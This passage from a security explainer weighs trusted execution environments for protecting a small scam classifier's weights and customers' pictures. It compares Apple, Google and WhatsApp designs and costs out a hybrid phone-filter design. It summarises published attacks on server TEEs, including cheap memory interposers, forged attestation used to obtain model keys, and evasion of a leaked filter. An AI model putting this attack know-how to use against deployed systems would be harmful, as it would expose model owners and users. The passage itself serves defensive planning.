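Early TEEs protected only the main processor. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, because large language models had shifted so much computation to GPUs. Intel now offers a service that lets an owner check a confidential virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs in one attestation procedure (Intel, 2026).

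The GPU's protection is weaker in that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, and H100s working together exchange data over unencrypted connections. Meta relies on the chip's packaging and the speed of the connections to make this data hard to intercept.

NVIDIA found "minimal performance overheads" when it tested the language model Qwen 3.5 on its newer Blackwell GPUs with different input lengths, output lengths and numbers of simultaneous requests. However, NVIDIA sells the hardware, and the result may not carry over to a small classifier. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe a buffer that holds encrypted data on its way to and from the GPU. Passing data through this buffer adds little time to a long calculation but could noticeably slow one that takes only a few milliseconds.

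The invented company can avoid the problem because its classifier is small enough to run without a GPU, on the server's main processor inside the confidential virtual machine.

### Phone enclaves and server enclaves

TEEs on phones and on servers use similar technology in opposite situations:

| | Enclave on a customer's device | TEE on a rented server | TEE on the model owner's server |
|---|---|---|---|
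| Owner of the machine | Customer | Cloud host | Model owner |
| Distrusted party | Customer | Cloud host, and possibly the model owner | Model owner |
| People with physical access | Customer | Cloud host's staff | Model owner's staff |
| Secret to protect | Weights | Weights, customers' data or both | Customers' data |

A TEE that can't resist physical attacks can still be useful on a server. A device holder can take a phone apart at home but has no access to a server in a data centre, where guards and cameras monitor the people who do.

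Chip designers have relied on this difference. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGX on personal computers could encrypt up to 512 MB of memory with strong guarantees. To cover 1 TB on servers, Intel switched to deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Intel also gave up protection against an attacker who puts old encrypted data back into memory.

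### Separate checks for weights and pictures

A server TEE can hide the weights from the cloud host and customers' pictures from the company that owns the model, but either protection can fail while the other holds. If the company's program inside the TEE copies every picture to a log that the company can read, customers have no privacy from the company, even though the host still can't see the weights. If the program keeps no pictures but the company left the weights unencrypted on the virtual machine's disk, the pictures are private but the host can copy the model.

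The company protects the weights by checking the attestation before it releases the file key. Because the company wrote the software, it only has to confirm that the server is running that software unmodified on a genuine chip.

To protect the pictures, the customer's phone has to check the hash of the server's program. A matching hash shows that the server runs a particular program, but not that the program deletes pictures. Someone independent therefore has to examine the program, and the phone has to reject any version that isn't on a public list.

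The weights can stay secret during that examination because the code around the model determines where each answer goes. Outsiders can confirm from that code that only the customer receives the answer. Meta takes this approach in Private Processing, where it puts the hash of each model in a public log but keeps the model private. It also loads models as plain numbers so that a model file can't contain a hidden program. When the weights are secret, outsiders can't tell what the model looks for, though they can with Scam Alert.

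### How Apple, Google and WhatsApp built their systems

Three large companies run AI models this way:

| System | Hardware | What the phone requires of a server | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple chips; on Google Cloud, Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip | Software that Apple has cryptographically approved | All the software binaries, and live servers in a research mode |
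| Google's Private AI Compute | AMD SEV-SNP and Google's own AI chips (TPUs) | A secret key that Google gives only to servers that pass attestation | Published hashes and a summary of an outside audit |
| WhatsApp's Private Processing | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 | A valid AMD report, with software listed in a log run by Cloudflare | Code and binaries, for eligible researchers |

When Apple announced its system in 2024, it promised to publish the software image of every production version (quoted in Willison, 2024). In 2026 it extended the system to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company doesn't rely on confidential computing alone there. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware it uses and, for components that could leak user data, requires attestation by security chips from at least two independent makers. It was still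 phasing in the full set of protections over the summer.

Google's design, described in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), leaves more of the checking to Google, whose internal systems examine each server's attestation and issue the key. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases. Its TPUs run on what it calls a hardened platform, with security "comparable to a typical TEE".

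All three systems are designed to protect users' data, and none of the documents lists the model's weights as something to protect. Meta's list of assets starts with messages, followed by the trusted software, the host machines and the encryption keys. Google and Meta run their own data centres, so they have no outside host to hide a model from. Apple puts models on Google's machines, but its stated concern there is still users' data.

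NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists model weights among the things its technology protects, including when a model runs on a customer's premises. NVIDIA also documents a configuration for AI labs that don't trust the owner of the building and machines. A classifier's owner can therefore use the same hardware to protect the classifier's weights, but would need its own key server and rules for releasing them.

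Strict privacy can make a model easier to copy. Google can limit queries without linking a person to a request, because a separate server exchanges the phone's credentials for an anonymous token. But Private AI Compute and Private Processing discard each request after answering it, so a classifier built the same way couldn't detect that someone had submitted 20 versions of the same forged receipt. The owner could keep hashes of recent pictures inside the TEE, but would have to disclose this and persuade customers to accept it.

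### Attacks on server TEEs

Researchers published three physical attacks on server TEEs in 2025 and another in 2026. In each, the attacker fits a small circuit board inside the server. Two other attacks from 2026 use only software.

| Attack | Year | Systems attacked | Access needed | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | Intel SGX, older memory | Physical | Protected data, including attestation keys |
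| Battering RAM | 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, older memory | Physical | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, current memory | Physical, plus control of the host's software | Attestation keys on Intel; signing keys on AMD |
| DDRop | 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, current memory | Brief physical access, plus control of the host's software | On TDX, protected memory and forged attestation |
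| Skyfall | 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | Data inside the processor, including a disk-encryption key |
| Mior | 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor, the firmware and an attached device | Protected memory and forged attestation |

The equipment is cheap. Earlier work had put the cost of such attacks at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, puts the cost at less than 50 euros. The parts for *DDRop* cost $159 (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). The defence therefore depends on who can get near the server, and KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes.

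Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that their server TEEs were never meant to resist someone with physical access. Intel (2025) declined to issue a formal vulnerability notice for WireTap and Battering RAM, though it said an optional integrity setting on newer chips adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix either. Chuang and colleagues add that Intel can't correct the memory encryption on existing chips with an update.

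The vendors' position is consistent with their technical documents, but it fits poorly with the promise to keep data safe from the cloud provider, whose staff have physical access to the machines. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks had only read data.

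Forged attestation is the worst of these results for a model owner. An attacker can start their own virtual machine, make it report the start-up hash of the owner's software, and request the model's file key from the key server. The report passes the server's check, so the server releases the key and the attacker doesn't need to break into the owner's virtual machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that Intel's optional integrity setting stopped them from reading other customers' virtual machines but not from forging the report of their own. Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from another computer while running the workload unprotected.

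*Mior* (2026) shows that forging a report doesn't always require opening the server. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the Mior team read and altered a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. The team tested only one chip, from AMD's Zen 5 generation, but considers the two previous generations potentially affected. *SKYFALL* recovers less, but it found a test machine's disk-encryption key, which is the same kind of secret as a model's file key. Unlike the physical attacks, both have fixes. AMD lists updates for its own components dated August 2026 and planned to send server makers the remaining firmware in November and December.

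These results undermine the assumption in Meta's threat model that defeating attestation would require collusion with the hardware vendors, since Mior did it without their help. However, Meta's app refuses servers whose firmware is older than a set version, so Meta can exclude unpatched machines once fixes are available.

A genuine attestation report may still come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on attackers who divert an attested connection to a compromised computer. The team tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The affected systems include Private Processing.

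The owner can partly remedy this by listing the processors installed in the cloud host's guarded data centres and having the key server refuse every other chip, even if its report is valid. Apple's hardware ledger could serve this purpose, and Meta now includes the identities of authorised host machines in its public log. Chuang and colleagues recommend the same approach. It stops outsiders who attack a server of their own, but the owner still has to trust the host's physical security.

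That may be enough protection for a classifier. A competitor who can steal the on-device version with a $100 phone and $50 of AI time would, to steal the server version, have to gain control of a cloud host's software and, for most of these attacks, get someone into the data centre. If the TEE failed, the weights would be as exposed as on an ordinary rented server, but they still wouldn't be on every customer's phone.

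### A local filter in front of a private model

The company could ship a weak filter on the phone, one whose loss it could tolerate, and upload to the server only the pictures that the filter flags as suspicious. Splitting one network between the device and a server exposes part of the private model, but this design keeps the whole private model on the server because the filter is a separate model.

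The company now handles 2 million pictures a day and plans for 10 million, from 500,000 customers. It makes these assumptions, all invented:

- One picture in 1,000 is a scam, so 10,000 arrive each day.
- The filter passes the most suspicious 2% of pictures, or 200,000 a day, to the server. They include 97% of the scams, or 9,700.
- The private model no longer has to fit on a phone, so the company makes it larger. It takes 100 milliseconds per picture on one processor core and catches 98% of the scams it receives, or 9,506.
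- The busiest moments bring five times the average load, and each upload is 20 KB.

| | Every picture goes to the server | The filter passes 2% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pictures per day | 10,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Average per second | 116 | 2.3 |
| Peak per second | 579 | 11.6 |
| Processor cores busy at the peak | 58 | 1.2 |
| Uploads per day | 200 GB | 4 GB |

One small server could handle the filtered load, with a second as backup. The system would catch 95% of scams, compared with 93% for the classifier now on the device. Even a perfect private model could not raise that above 97%, because the filter would miss 300 scams a day and never upload them.

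The filter also makes a stricter query limit possible. Customers receive an average of 20 pictures a day and would upload an average of 0.4 a day, so the company could limit each account to ten uploads a day instead of the 200 considered earlier. A competitor who wanted 60,000 answers within a month, enough to train a surrogate, would then need 200 accounts instead of ten. If the company tied each account to one attested phone, the phones alone would cost $20,000 at $100 each. A customer who reached the limit would get the filter's less accurate results for the rest of the day.

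### What the filter gives away

Anyone can extract the filter, but it isn't worth much to a competitor. About 19 in 20 of the pictures it flags are harmless, so nobody could sell it as a scam detector. The app also can't rely on the filter when a customer is offline, because it could only mark pictures as suspicious and would usually be wrong.

An evader gains more, because a scammer who has the filter's weights can alter a picture until the filter no longer flags it, so it never reaches the server. A low upload threshold makes this harder. Suppose the filter gives the bank letter from the earlier example the same score of 0.93, and the app uploads anything that scores at least 0.1. The evader must reduce the total z from 2.59 to below −2.20, a change of 4.8, whereas a change of 1.2 was enough to get below the old warning threshold of 0.8. The evader in the earlier example, who could reduce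 z by 2.5, would no longer get through. One willing to alter the picture more visibly still might, so the company has to update the filter often.

The filter can also reveal something about the private model. If the company trained it to imitate the private model's answers, evaders could practise on it as a surrogate. The company should train the filter on other pictures and start from a different public base model.

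### Encrypted messages

An app that automatically uploads 2% of the pictures from an end-to-end encrypted chat breaks the promise of the encryption. If the server model ran in a TEE, the company's staff couldn't see the pictures, but the pictures would still leave the phone without anyone requesting it. WhatsApp's rule for Private Processing is that Meta can't cause any data to be shared without the user's action. Under that rule, the company's app could only show a button offering to check a suspicious picture online.

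Each customer would see the button about once every two and a half days, nearly always for a harmless picture, and many would learn to ignore it. If customers uploaded the picture 30% of the times they saw the button, the server would catch about 2,850 of the 10,000 daily scams. The current on-device classifier would catch 9,300 without uploading anything. Meta has a server TEE available and still runs Scam Alert on the phone.

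Even with consent, an upload lets anyone who sees the phone contact the server infer that its owner probably received a suspicious picture, whether or not they can read the picture. The company's app could hide this by sending dummy uploads, but five for every real one would raise the load from 200,000 to 1.2 million uploads a day. Meta guards against a similar leak inside Private Processing by hiding the amount of traffic to classification models, which could reveal their answers.

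### When the hybrid pays for itself

The company guesses that the hybrid would lower the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 2%. The remaining 2% covers break-ins and surrogates trained on the server's answers. Because the company wouldn't mind losing the filter, it could also drop the key server, the disguise, the hardening and the annual test, which together cost $5,600 a year. A successful theft would cost five times as much at the larger size because the company would have five times the sales to lose.

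| Yearly figures | 2 million pictures a day | 10 million pictures a day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected theft loss, classifier on the device | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected theft loss, hybrid | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Protection no longer needed | $5,600 | $5,600 |
| Cost of ordinary servers | $12,000 | $15,000 |
| Net gain from the hybrid | −$400 | $20,600 |

A confidential virtual machine, with published code and an outside audit, would cost an estimated $15,000 more. If server costs rise evenly with use, the hybrid with that protection would break even at about 8 million pictures a day. This figure covers only pictures the app may upload automatically. For encrypted chats, the company would still need the full classifier on the device, where a thief could take it. The company is therefore keeping its classifier on the device for now. Before building the hybrid, it will count how many of its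 customers' pictures come from encrypted chats.
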